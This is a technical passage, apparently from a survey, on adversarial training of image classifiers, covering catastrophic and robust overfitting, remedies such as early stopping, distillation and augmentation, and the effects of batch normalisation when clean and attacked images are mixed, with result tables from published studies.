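Noise-augmented FGSM (N-FGSM) doubles the range of the starting noise, takes a step equal to the budget and leaves out the projection. A perturbation value with a positive gradient ends anywhere between −8 and +24, so the values no longer gather at the edge. Some lie well outside the range allowed in the test attack.

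Andriushchenko and Flammarion's gradient alignment method penalizes the curvature of the loss directly. The penalty grows as the loss gradients at an image and at a random nearby point differ more in direction. If the gradient were the same everywhere within the perturbation budget, FGSM would find the exact worst case. The penalty takes a lot of extra computation because the program has to differentiate a gradient, which requires a second backward pass.

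Lin's own remedy, abnormal adversarial examples regularisation (AAER), penalises the overshooting:

$$\mathrm{AAER}=\lambda_1\,\frac{n}{m}\Big(\lambda_2\,A+\lambda_3\max\big(V_{\mathrm{abn}}-V_{\mathrm{norm}},\,0\big)\Big)$$

Here n of the m images in a batch are abnormal, and A is the average amount by which the attack step lowered their loss. V is the average squared change in the class scores during that step, computed separately for abnormal and normal images. The developer chooses the three λ weights. Ordinary FGSM training already computes all these quantities, so the penalty adds almost no time.

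The next table gives AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs, for PreActResNet-18 networks trained for 30 epochs without early stopping. The thesis dates from 2025, but Lin and two colleagues first published AAER in 2023.

| Training method | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM with random start | 43.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 11.0 |
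| N-FGSM | 44.4% | 30.3% | 19.1% | 6.8% | 11.0 |
| N-FGSM with AAER | 44.8% | 30.8% | 20.2% | 8.5% | 11.2 |
| Gradient alignment | 44.8% | 30.1% | 19.6% | 7.9% | 36.1 |
| Two-step PGD | 43.0% | 28.6% | 18.5% | 3.8% | 16.4 |
| Ten-step PGD (20 steps at 32/255) | 47.0% | 33.3% | 22.3% | 11.5% | 59.1 (ten steps) |

The stronger noise accounts for most of the improvement. AAER adds only about 0.4 points to N-FGSM at 8/255 and 1.1 points at 16/255. Its weights also need tuning, and Lin used different values for different budgets and networks. In the version with the ordinary random start, lowering one weight from 3.25 to 2.25 brought the collapse back at 16/255.

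AAER matters more at 32/255, where N-FGSM is unreliable. Another chapter of the thesis reports 0.0% for N-FGSM at this budget instead of 6.8%. N-FGSM's accuracy under 50-step PGD also varied so much between runs (mean 8.3%, standard deviation 7.9) that at least one run had probably collapsed.

Every one-step method in the table is at least 2 points behind ten-step PGD at every budget. N-FGSM takes less than a fifth as long as ten-step PGD, so it is a sensible way to compare settings at 8/255, but ten-step PGD is worth the extra time for a final model. Two-step PGD is a poor choice if robustness is the only aim, because it takes longer than N-FGSM and is less robust at all four budgets, though its clean accuracy at 8/255 is about 5 points higher.

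Changing the loss to TRADES doesn't prevent the collapse. When training used a one-step attack, the ordinary random start and a TRADES weight of 6, Lin measured 11.3% accuracy under 50-step PGD at 8/255, and nearly 0% at larger perturbation budgets.

### The slow decline in multi-step training

Standard image classifiers usually improve, or at least don't get worse, with longer training. Rice and colleagues showed that this isn't true of adversarial training. They trained networks on four image datasets under both l-infinity and l2 budgets, and measured accuracy under PGD throughout. The table compares the highest robust test accuracy during training with the average over the last five epochs.

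| Image collection | Norm and budget | Best | Last | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | l-infinity, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 6.6 |
| SVHN | l2, 128/255 | 74.8% | 73.6% | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | l-infinity, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | l2, 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | l-infinity, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | l2, 128/255 | 43.2% | 37.5% | 5.7 |
| ImageNet | l-infinity, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 22.8 |
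| ImageNet | l2, 76/255 | 37.0% | 5.2% | 31.8 |

The ImageNet drops are harder to compare with the others because Rice and colleagues obtained them by continuing to train networks that other researchers had released. The l-infinity result also still varied by almost 9 points over the last five epochs.

On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy peaked shortly after epoch 100, when the training program first cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update. The timing suggests that the cut might have caused the later decline, but accuracy still declined when Rice and colleagues tried several schedules that lowered the rate more smoothly. These schedules made the accuracy curves smoother, but all of them reached a lower peak than the schedule with sudden cuts.

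Smaller networks also overfit. Rice and colleagues varied the width of a WideResNet and found a large gap in robust accuracy between the best and last checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) at every width. Wider networks still reached higher peak robust accuracy, so reducing the width to prevent overfitting would lower robustness.

The decline has also distorted comparisons between training methods. Zhang and colleagues reported 56.6% robust accuracy for TRADES, which looked like a large advance on ordinary PGD training. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end of the schedule, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%. Their best checkpoint from ordinary PGD training reached 57.7% under the same kind of 20-step attack. At least part of the apparent advance came from stopping training earlier.

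### Memorised images and unsuitable labels

One explanation for robust overfitting is that the network memorises training images it can't classify robustly by any general rule. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, searched for such images by training 60 networks per architecture, using six methods with ten random seeds each. They took every network at its most robust epoch and collected the training images that all 60 got wrong. They found 5,217 of these "robustly unlearnable" images for ResNet-18, about a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training set, and 1,559 for WideResNet-34-10. Since the larger network can learn many of the images that the smaller one can't, most of the ResNet-18 images can't simply be damaged or mislabelled.

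These counts show that hard images exist, but not that memorising them causes the decline. Lin came closer to testing this by removing images during training. In ordinary training without attacks, removing the images whose loss became small only after overfitting had begun shrank the gap between training and test accuracy from 4.84 to 4.42 points. Removing images whose loss had been small all along widened it to 5.57. Lin saw the same sudden rise in the number of low-loss images when robust overfitting began, and removing them reduced the decline there too. The ordinary-training result is a useful control, but the 0.4-point improvement is small.

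The number of hard images doesn't predict how severe the decline will be. The number falls by two-thirds from ResNet-18 to WideResNet-28-10, yet Rice and colleagues found a substantial decline at every width. This doesn't refute the explanation, because wider networks may have more capacity to memorise the hard images that remain.

Dong and colleagues proposed another explanation in 2022, based on the training labels. An alteration may make a picture of a cat less clearly a cat, but standard training still pushes the network to give "cat" a probability of 1. Fitting such labels exactly would mean learning noise. If this is right, the decline should be weaker when the alterations are small, and labels that allow for some uncertainty should reduce it.

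Larger alterations should make the labels fit worse and so make the decline more severe. The evidence at small budgets is consistent with this. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, trained CIFAR-10 networks at budgets from 2/255 to 8/255 and found that the decline was weak at 2/255 and more severe at larger budgets. The evidence above 8/255 is less clear. The drop from the best to the last checkpoint was 5.3 points at 8/255, 4.6 at 12/255 and 3.2 at 16/255. But the best accuracy also fell as the budget grew, and the drops were 11%, 12% and 10% of the best accuracy at each budget, so the decline may have levelled off rather than weakened.

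Softer labels reduce robust overfitting, but this is weak support for the label explanation, because softer labels would also make the model less likely to memorise hard images.

### Features shared between classes

Wei and colleagues proposed that the network stops using features that several classes share. Wheels, for example, are evidence for both "automobile" and "truck". They are useful for robust classification because they help the network rule out the eight other CIFAR-10 classes, but they also raise the score for "truck" on a picture of a car. This matters little early in training because the loss is still large. Later, the network can lower its training loss further by relying on features that belong to only one class, even if this makes it less robust on new images.

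To measure this, Wei and colleagues computed how much each feature in the network's last hidden layer contributed to the correct class's score on attacked test images. They averaged these contributions over each class to get one list per class, then compared the lists for each pair of classes by cosine similarity, which is 1 if the lists are proportional and 0 if the classes share no features. Their measure, class attribution similarity (CAS), sums the positive similarities over all 90 ordered pairs of different classes.

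| Training budget | CAS at epoch 10 | CAS at best | CAS at last | Robust accuracy at epoch 10 | Robust accuracy at best | Robust accuracy at last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 16.7 | 25.6 | 9.0 | 36.9% | 47.8% | 42.5% |
| 12/255 | 15.6 | 18.9 | 8.7 | 29.8% | 38.7% | 34.1% |
| 16/255 | 14.4 | 17.5 | 8.4 | 23.8% | 31.3% | 28.1% |

With a perturbation budget of 8/255, the average similarity between classes fell from about 0.28 at the best checkpoint to 0.10 at the last. At 2/255, where robust overfitting is weak, the similarity hardly differed between the two checkpoints. Wei and colleagues found the same late fall in CAS on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, under an l2 budget and in a small vision transformer. After a catastrophic collapse, CAS was only 2.1.

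They also analysed a linear classifier with three classes. Each class has one feature of its own and shares one with each of the other two. All the features have mean μ and standard deviation σ when present. An attacker with budget ε can reduce the lead that any feature gives the correct class by 2ε. The class's own feature gives an average lead of μ. A shared feature gives a lead only over the class that lacks it, so the closest rival is the one facing the weaker of the two shared features. That weaker feature averages μ − σ/√π. Training that minimises the worst-case loss therefore drops the shared features once the budget exceeds

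$$\varepsilon_0=\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\mu-\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}}\Big)$$

but keeps the class's own feature up to a budget of μ/2. Wei and colleagues proved that keeping the shared features would still make correct classification under attack more likely. The model thus shows how a lower training loss can go with worse robustness. It describes where training ends up at a given budget, however, and doesn't explain why robust accuracy would first rise and then fall within a single run.

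CAS is also an imperfect guide to robustness. At 8/255, the last checkpoint had about half the CAS of epoch 10 but was 5.6 points more robust. In the experiments, shared features and robust accuracy decline together after the peak. Testing whether the loss of shared features causes the drop in robust accuracy would require preserving those features during training, without also softening the labels, and checking whether robust accuracy still fell.

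The three explanations can all be partly true. Exact labels may lead a network to memorise hard images, and it may do so using features specific to one class. The evidence for memorisation is somewhat stronger because overfitting decreased when Lin removed the suspect images.

### What the remedies gain

Early stopping is the easiest remedy and the baseline for judging the others. The developer measures robust accuracy on held-out images after each epoch and keeps the best checkpoint. Choosing the checkpoint on the test images would make the reported score slightly too high, so Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 of the CIFAR-10 training images. With a PreActResNet-18, the checkpoint they chose reached 53.1% robust test accuracy. The best checkpoint on the test images reached 53.3%, so choosing on held-out images lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points.

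They then tested other remedies on the same architecture, tuning each one:

| Remedy | Robust accuracy at the end | Best during training |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on 1,000 held-out images | 53.1% (chosen checkpoint) | 53.3% |
| l1 penalty on the weights | 47.0% | 51.4% |
| l2 penalty on the weights (weight decay) | 44.8% | 53.6% |
| Cutout, which blanks out part of each image | 51.2% | 53.3% |
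| Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels | 50.9% | 53.7% |
| 500,000 extra images with labels from a standard classifier | 52.9% | 59.8% |

Cutout and mixup improved the final network much more than weight decay did, but neither beat early stopping. Combining them with early stopping added at most 0.4 points. Only the extra images raised peak robust accuracy substantially, by 6.5 points. Later developers also achieved this effect with generated images. Robust accuracy fluctuated widely from epoch to epoch in the run with extra images, so early stopping was still needed to get the benefit.

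Augmentation seems to work better with weight averaging, which keeps a running average of the network's weights during training and uses the averaged network for prediction. *Fixing Data Augmentation* (2021) found that the two together raised robust accuracy, whereas Rice and colleagues had measured only small gains from augmentation alone.

Adversarial weight perturbation perturbs the weights as well as the images during training. Before each update, it moves the weights slightly in the direction that raises the loss, and computes the update there. This favours networks whose loss stays low when their weights change slightly. Researchers developed it to improve robustness on new images, and it does not prevent catastrophic overfitting. In Lin's one-step training at 16/255, the network with weight perturbation had 88.5% clean accuracy and 0.0% under AutoAttack. Lin avoided the collapse by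 carrying the weight changes over from one iteration to the next and making them largest in the early layers. This raised AutoAttack accuracy to 15.7%, still below the 19.1% of plain N-FGSM at the same budget.

Soft labels replace the single correct answer with a probability for every class. In adversarial distillation, these probabilities come from a teacher, a robust network that the developer has already trained. The new network, the student, learns from a mixture of the two kinds of label:

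$$(1-\lambda)\,L_{\mathrm{CE}}\big(f(x+\delta),y\big)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x+\delta)/T,\;f_0(x+\delta)/T\big)$$

The first term is the cross-entropy loss with the ordinary label. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher f₀'s on the same attacked image. Dividing the class scores by a temperature T above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme.

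Wei and colleagues cite 2021 work by Chen and colleagues in which soft labels raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 41% to 48%. The gain is large if the alternative is to train to the end, but Wei and colleagues' own network reached 47.8% at its best checkpoint with ordinary labels. The two experiments aren't directly comparable, but early stopping might have achieved much of the same gain. A remedy for robust overfitting should therefore be compared with the best checkpoint of ordinary training, chosen on held-out images.

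### When a robust teacher makes the student worse

Adversarial distillation can also worsen robust overfitting. Lee and Chung first used teachers with the same architecture as the student. A teacher from its most robust epoch reduced the student's decline in robust accuracy, while one from the end of training increased it, which is consistent with the later teacher passing on its own overfitting. However, a teacher's robust accuracy was a poor guide to how well its student would do. Some highly robust outside teachers caused severe overfitting in the student, while others prevented it.

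They traced the difference to the hard images that a small student can't learn robustly. A large teacher may classify many of them confidently, using features that the student is unable to represent. In their two-class analysis, let f be the student's score for the correct class, σ(f) the probability this gives it, and q the teacher's probability for that class. The slope of the distillation loss with respect to f is then

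$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial f}=\sigma(f)-q$$

A student that can't use the relevant feature starts with a score near zero, so σ(f) is about 0.5. If the teacher is also unsure and q is 0.5, the slope is zero and the student learns nothing from the image. If the teacher is confident and q is close to 1, the slope is about −0.5, and training keeps raising the student's score, which the student can only achieve by memorising meaningless details of that image. Lee and Chung proved that in their model this memorised noise eventually overwhelms the useful features and ruins the student's robustness on new images.

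The proof relies on strong simplifications. It assumes that the student has two layers and cannot respond at all to the feature in the hard images. It also allows only a small number of hard images, growing at most logarithmically with input size, whereas ResNet-18 had more than 5,000. The experiments with real images are therefore important support. In them, the teacher's uncertainty on the hard images was a strong indicator of the student's robustness.

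The result also bears on the rival explanations of robust overfitting. Wei and colleagues argued that soft labels work because a teacher detects the features that classes share. A highly robust teacher should do this well, so shared features alone can't easily explain its failure. The failure is easier to explain if the student is memorising images beyond its capacity.

For someone choosing a teacher, Lee and Chung recommend measuring its entropy on the hard images:

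$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$$

where p_i is the teacher's probability for class i. On CIFAR-10, entropy runs from 0 for complete certainty to about 2.3 when all ten classes are equally likely. The developer first trains several small networks of the student's architecture, takes each at its most robust epoch, and collects the training images that all of them get wrong. Ten ResNet-18 networks trained with ordinary PGD left 8,360 such images, compared with 5,217 for the full set of 60 networks, so a smaller search gives a longer and less strict list. Among teachers of similar robustness, the one with the higher entropy on those images is the better choice, provided that it is still confident on the images the student can learn.

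## Batch normalisation when clean and attacked images are mixed

AutoAttack can easily defeat a network even when its training avoided both kinds of overfitting. One possible cause is training on clean and attacked images together, which developers do to keep clean accuracy high. They usually average the loss on the clean images with the loss on the attacked ones. The resulting network often looks robust under a short PGD attack. For several years, researchers blamed the failure on batch normalisation, a standard layer in convolutional networks, but later experiments support only part of that explanation.

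### Training mode and evaluation mode

Batch normalisation keeps the features inside a network on a steady scale, which makes training faster and more stable. For a feature value z in one channel, the layer computes

$$y=a\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}+b$$

where μ and σ are a mean and standard deviation for that channel. The network learns the scale a and the offset b by gradient descent, like its other weights.

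The layer's mode determines where μ and σ come from. In training mode, the layer computes them from the current batch, so the output for one image depends on the other images in its batch. In evaluation mode, it uses stored averages, which the program builds up during training. Awais, Shamshad and Bae (2020), in *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach*, write the update after each batch as

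$$\mu_{\mathrm{stored}}\leftarrow(1-\tau)\,\mu_{\mathrm{stored}}+\tau\,\mu_{\mathrm{batch}}$$

with the same rule for the variance. If τ is 0.1, a common setting, the latest 22 batches supply about 90% of the stored average.

### One mean and variance for two groups

Suppose a channel has a mean of 0 on clean images and 1 on attacked images, with a variance of 1 in each group. A batch with equal numbers of both has a mean of 0.5. Its variance is 1.25, because the distance between the group means adds 0.25 to the variance within each group. After normalisation, the clean group is centred at about −0.45 and the attacked group at about +0.45, whereas normalising them separately would centre both at 0. The learned offset can't correct this, because it moves both groups by the same amount.

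A shared mean and variance therefore fits neither group, but that alone may not do much harm. If every training batch has the same mix, the later layers receive the groups at −0.45 and +0.45 in both training and testing, so they can adapt.

A different problem arises if clean and attacked images go through the same layer in separate batches. In training mode, the layer subtracts each batch's own mean, so both groups are centred at 0, while the stored mean settles near 0.5 and the stored variance near 1. In evaluation mode, the layer uses these stored values, so the groups move to −0.5 and +0.5, where the later layers were not trained on them. This mismatch may be why Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), found it important to put normal and adversarial examples in the same batch.

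Attacks shift the statistics of real networks, as Awais and colleagues measured in a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10. When they replaced the stored averages with the mean and variance of the attacked batch, accuracy under PGD rose from 23.1% to 46.6%. This is poor evidence of added robustness, since the attack was weak enough to leave an undefended network with 23.1% accuracy.

### Xie and Yuille's ImageNet experiments

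The best-known evidence against mixing comes from Xie and Yuille's *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (2019). They trained a ResNet-152 on ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 16/255, four times RobustBench's budget for that dataset. They used targeted PGD, an attack that aims to make the network predict a randomly chosen wrong class. The attack ran for 30 steps of 1/255 in training and up to 2,000 steps in testing.

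The baseline gave equal weight to clean and attacked images and kept 20.9% accuracy under the 2,000-step attack. Training on attacked images alone raised this to 39.2%. Removing only some of the clean images did not always help. Accuracy fell to 15.3% when 60% of them remained, but rose to 32.1% when 20% remained.

Xie and Yuille suggested that clean and attacked images come from two different domains, and that batch normalisation fails because it estimates one set of statistics for both. They tested this by giving each kind of image its own batches and normalisation layers, while sharing all the other weights. They also tried group normalisation, which computes statistics separately for each image.

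| Training images and normalisation | Clean accuracy | 10-step PGD | 100-step PGD | 2,000-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean and attacked, shared batch normalisation | 78.0% | 56.2% | 35.6% | 20.9% |
| Attacked only | 62.3% | 52.5% | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| Clean and attacked, separate layers (those for attacked images) | 64.4% | 51.8% | 40.9% | 38.3% |
| Clean and attacked, group normalisation | 67.5% | 52.1% | 41.9% | 39.0% |

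Against ten-step PGD, the mixed network with shared layers appears to be the most robust of the four, and it has by far the best clean accuracy. Against 2,000-step PGD, it is the least robust. The other three lose little accuracy after the first few hundred steps.

Mixed training with shared layers also depended heavily on the strength of the training attack. When that attack used five steps instead of 30, accuracy under the long attack fell to zero, whereas the network trained only on attacked images kept 35.9%.

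Xie and Yuille thought that models trained on a mix of clean and attacked images could still be robust when the perturbation budget was smaller or the dataset simpler. They reported that mixed training stayed robust on ImageNet at 8/255 and cited similar results for CIFAR-10, but stronger tests have since contradicted the CIFAR-10 results.

### The same comparison under AutoAttack

Xie and Yuille measured the 18.3-point gain against targeted PGD, before AutoAttack existed. Later researchers have used AutoAttack to compare shared and separate layers, but on other networks and datasets. In *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024; not the team that developed TRADES) trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with equal weight on clean and attacked images. They also separated the layer's statistics (μ and σ) from its learned scale and offset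 (a and b) to find out which part matters. Where a network has two sets of either, the table shows results for the attacked-image set.

| Statistics | Scale and offset | Clean, 8/255 | 10-step PGD, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Shared | 88.1% | 49.8% | 7.0% | 0.5% |
| Separate | Separate | 82.8% | 51.3% | 46.2% | 23.1% |
| Shared | Separate | 81.9% | 51.0% | 44.6% | 23.4% |
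| Separate | Shared | 85.5% | 49.4% | 43.0% | 10.6% |

(For the fully separate network at 16/255, the paper also prints 22.5%.)

The evidence against fully shared layers is much stronger under AutoAttack. At 8/255, fully shared and fully separate layers differ by less than 2 points under ten-step PGD, but by 39 points under AutoAttack. The fully shared network's accuracy is almost 43 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, which strongly suggests masked gradients.

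The result for dropping clean images probably holds too. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) trained a ResNet-18 only on attacked images, with settings that the 2024 team largely copied, and measured 48.5% accuracy under AutoAttack. The 7.0% figure comes from a different paper, and Pang and colleagues kept their best checkpoint, but neither difference could plausibly explain a gap of 41 points.

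### Are the statistics to blame?

Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022), in *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training*, found that layer and group normalisation can also fail when clean and attacked images are mixed. Both methods compute their statistics within each image, so mixed statistics can't be the whole problem. The networks were ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet at 4/255, on both kinds of image. When both kinds shared the same normalisation layers, robust accuracy fell to almost zero by the end of training with batch, layer and group normalisation. Giving each kind of image its own scale and offset fixed all three. With batch normalisation, this gave robust accuracy of over 34%, matching fully separate layers, even though the statistics were still shared.

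This contradicts Xie and Yuille's result for group normalisation. Rebuffi and colleagues attribute the difference to their untargeted attack, which is harder to resist because it succeeds with any wrong class. This explanation is plausible, but the two studies also used different networks and budgets.

Xie and Yuille also offered as evidence a plot of the stored averages, which differed clearly between the layers used for clean images and those used for attacked images. The 2024 team pointed out that the two sets of layers also had different scales and offsets, which change the features that reach every later layer. When they passed both kinds of image through the same scales and offsets, the statistics were almost identical. They also found that random noise of 16/255 shifted the statistics of an ordinary network about as much as an attack of that size did. The network's accuracy was 86.6%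 with the noise and zero under the attack, so the size of the shift is a poor guide to the damage.

Zhang and colleagues proposed instead that mixed training gives the network two conflicting tasks, accuracy on clean images and robustness on attacked ones, and that a few separate weights let it do both. When they shared all the normalisation layers and separated only the final classifier, AutoAttack accuracy at 16/255 rose from 0.5% to 16.5%. When they kept everything shared but penalised differences between the clean and attacked predictions, much as TRADES does, it rose to 23.6%, as good as with separate normalisation layers. This may be why TRADES can train on both kinds of image through shared layers without failing in the same way. Such a penalty doesn't always help this much, and Xie and Yuille gained only 2.1 points from a related one.

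The two-task explanation fits more of the evidence, since it also covers networks without batch statistics. However, if clean and attacked images have nearly the same statistics, it does not easily explain why separating only the statistics raises accuracy from 7.0% to 43.0% at 8/255 (last row of the table).

It is also unclear how much robustness the scale and offset can add to an ordinary network. Xie and Yuille took an ImageNet network trained on clean images, retrained only its normalisation layers on attacked images, and got 0% accuracy under their long attack. Walter, Stutz and Schiele (2022), in *On Fragile Features and Batch Normalization in Adversarial Training*, found that the same procedure gave moderate robustness on CIFAR-10.

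Researchers still use the two-domain idea for other purposes. *DisCoPatch* (Caetano, Viviers and colleagues, 2025) fills each batch with patches of a single image and uses the batch statistics to detect images unlike the training data. Its detector is trained to tell real patches from generated and reconstructed ones, so its success doesn't explain why mixed adversarial training fails.

### Choosing a layer at test time

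A network with separate batch normalisation layers for clean and attacked images has to use one set for each test image, even though nobody knows whether the image has been attacked. In the CIFAR-10 experiments at 8/255, the layers for clean images gave 94.9% accuracy on clean images and 0.1% under AutoAttack, while the layers for attacked images gave 82.8% on clean images and 46.2% under AutoAttack. If a detector chose between the two sets, an attacker could try to fool the detector as well.

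Blending the batch normalisation layers for clean images with those for attacked images doesn't avoid the choice between clean and robust accuracy. In *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tried a range of blends in a ResNet-26 trained on ImageNet with a perturbation limit of 8/255. With only the clean layers, the network had 69.7% clean accuracy and 0% accuracy under APGD-CE, the first attack in AutoAttack. With 90% of the weight on the layers for attacked images, clean accuracy was 57.1% and accuracy under APGD-CE was 6.3%.

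Rebuffi and colleagues found the same problem in a vision transformer with 86 million weights. They used separate classification tokens for clean and attacked images and shared the rest of the model. The classification token is a learned vector of 768 numbers that the transformer processes along with the image patches. The table gives the model's accuracy on ImageNet, using 40-step PGD at 4/255 as the attack.

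| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 82.6% | 0% |
| Attacked images only | 76.9% | 56.2% |
| Both, everything shared | 82.4% | 0% |
| Both, separate tokens: clean token | 83.6% | 0.01% |
| Both, separate tokens: attacked token | 77.7% | 49.9% |

A claim of "83.6% clean and 49.9% robust accuracy" for this transformer would combine results from two different classifiers. Clean and robust accuracy describe a single classifier only if both are measured with the same token or, in a convolutional network, the same normalisation layers.

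### AdvProp and the use of attacks for clean accuracy

AdvProp, which Xie, Yuille and four colleagues published in 2019, trains on clean and attacked images with separate batch normalisation layers for each, then uses only the clean layers for prediction. This avoids having to choose between them at test time, but gives up robustness. The attacked images act as a regulariser, making the shared weights generalise better to clean images.

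The clean token in the table above applies this idea to a transformer, and it improved clean accuracy by 0.9 points over ordinary training. Putting 60% of the loss on attacked images, instead of half, increased the gain to 1.1 points. On CIFAR-10, the same method raised a transformer's clean accuracy from 94.6% to 97.1% with a perturbation budget of 2/255 in training.

Larger budgets can reverse the gain. On SVHN, clean accuracy rose from 97.9% to 98.4% at 1/255 but fell to 96.2% at 8/255. Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-26 at 8/255 that, using its clean layers, was 3 points less accurate than an ordinarily trained one. The training attack also needs more than one step. Two one-step methods lowered the ImageNet transformer's clean accuracy by more than a point and left it with no robustness, which Rebuffi and colleagues attributed to catastrophic overfitting. Readers who see that a model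 used "adversarial training" should therefore check which layers it uses for prediction, because an AdvProp model may have no robustness.

### Which images go into a batch

For robust accuracy, the simplest choice is to train only on attacked images. Using separate batch normalisation layers for clean and attacked images gave lower robust accuracy in all three comparisons: 38.3% against 39.2% for the ResNet-152, 49.9% against 56.2% for the transformer, and 46.2% against 48.5% for the CIFAR-10 networks. Clean accuracy rose by 2.1, 0.8 and 0.3 points respectively. Separate layers are worth using mainly when the developer also wants the clean version of the network.

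A developer who needs clean images in training and a single set of layers should use a loss like that of TRADES, which ties the predictions on clean and attacked images together. Simply averaging the clean and adversarial losses is riskier. When it fails, clean accuracy is typically close to that of ordinary training and the score under ten-step PGD is respectable. The CIFAR-10 network at 16/255 had 93.7% clean accuracy and 29.9% under PGD, but only 0.5% under AutoAttack.

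### Which mode generates the training attacks

A ten-step attack passes each batch through the network ten times before the pass that updates the weights. If the batch normalisation layers stay in training mode during the attack, every pass also updates the stored averages, so ten of every eleven updates come from unfinished attacks. With τ at 0.1, about 90% of the stored average comes from the last two training iterations. Running the attack in evaluation mode prevents this, because its passes leave the averages unchanged.

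Pang and colleagues compared generating the attacks in training mode and in evaluation mode on CIFAR-10 with six architectures. They recommend evaluation mode because it raised clean accuracy by 0.9 to 1.9 points, while AutoAttack accuracy changed by −0.3 to +0.2 points. The original TRADES code used evaluation mode, whereas Mądry and colleagues and Rice and colleagues used training mode. A difference of about a point in clean accuracy between two published methods may therefore come from this setting alone. Other neglected settings affect robustness more. For example, raising the weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.0005 increased the AutoAttack accuracy of a WideResNet-34-10 from 46.4% to 52.2%.

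The program must return to training mode before the pass that updates the weights. If it never does, the stored averages keep their initial values, which are normally a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in every channel.

### How to update the stored averages

Even when all training images are attacked, the stored averages may not match the batch statistics. Xie and Yuille found that the batch means of their ResNet-152 agreed with the stored ones late in training, but some variances did not. They therefore normalised with the stored averages during the last ten epochs, so that the network trained under the same conditions as at test time. Accuracy under the 2,000-step attack rose from 39.2% to 42.2%, and clean accuracy hardly changed. The change raised accuracy under attack by 1.3 to 3.3 points in all twelve combinations of training method and attack length they tried. These gains were also measured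 with targeted PGD and could be smaller under AutoAttack.

Stored averages work only with the scales and offsets in use when they were computed, but they can come from either clean or attacked images. When the 2024 team combined the attacked-image scales and offsets with the stored averages of the clean layers, AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255 fell from 46.2% to 9.2%. When they recomputed the averages by passing clean images through the network with the attacked-image scales and offsets, accuracy was 46.6%.

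A developer can check for a mismatch by comparing accuracy on the same held-out images in training mode and evaluation mode. Only the evaluation-mode accuracy counts as a result, because predictions in training mode depend on the other images in the batch. If accuracy is much lower in evaluation mode, the developer can recompute the running averages by passing training images through the trained network in training mode without updating the weights, and then run AutoAttack again in evaluation mode.

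## Whether removing or replacing batch normalisation helps

Some researchers think that batch normalisation makes networks easier to attack even when clean and attacked images aren't mixed, and they recommend leaving it out. They claim both that the layer makes a network more fragile when it trains on clean images alone and that it lowers the robust accuracy that adversarial training can reach. Many experiments support the first claim, but they don't settle the second, because adversarial training changes what a network learns.

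### The evidence by kind of training and attack

*Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* (Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues, 2019) compared the same networks trained on clean images with and without the layer. *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability* (Benz, Zhang and Kweon, 2020) repeated the comparison on more networks and tried adversarial training as well. The table lists both papers' results alongside those of Awais and colleagues and Wang and colleagues. VGG networks are convolutional networks without the shortcut connections of a ResNet.

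| Training images | Study and network | Attack and budget | Accuracy under attack with batch normalisation | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Galloway and colleagues, 8-layer VGG, CIFAR-10 | 20-step PGD, 0.03 | 35.7% | 52.9% |
| Clean | Benz and colleagues, ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | PGD, 1/255 | 36.4% | 49.3% |
| Clean | Awais and colleagues, ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | PGD, 0.02 | 23.8% | 39.0% |
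| Clean | Wang and colleagues, ResNet-50, ImageNet | APGD-CE, 8/255 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Attacked | Benz and colleagues, ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | PGD | No visible difference | No visible difference |
| Clean and attacked | Wang and colleagues, ResNet-50, ImageNet | Both APGD attacks, 8/255 | 6.2% | 9.4% |

Removing batch normalisation clearly helps ordinarily trained networks against weak attacks. At a perturbation size of 8/255, however, Wang and colleagues measured no robustness with or without it, so removing it cannot replace adversarial training.

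The budget of 0.03 in the first row is close to the usual 8/255 only if it applies to the original colour values, which Galloway and colleagues had rescaled to unit variance. If their attack applied 0.03 to the rescaled values, the real budget was only about 2/255. That would explain how an undefended network kept more than half its accuracy. Galloway and colleagues wrote that their attacks were enough to reveal a difference between networks but were not a formal security evaluation.

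The amount of robust accuracy lost with batch normalisation varied considerably. On SVHN, averaged over five seeds, batch normalisation raised clean accuracy from 92.6% to 94.5% and lowered accuracy under PGD from 27% to 10%. For a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, it lowered accuracy under PGD only from 20.3% to 14.9%. Galloway and colleagues also attacked four pairs of publicly released ImageNet networks. The networks with batch normalisation were 8.5 to 11.0 points worse in top-five accuracy, but only 2.4 to 4.2 points worse in top-one accuracy.

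### Do outdated averages cause the fragility?

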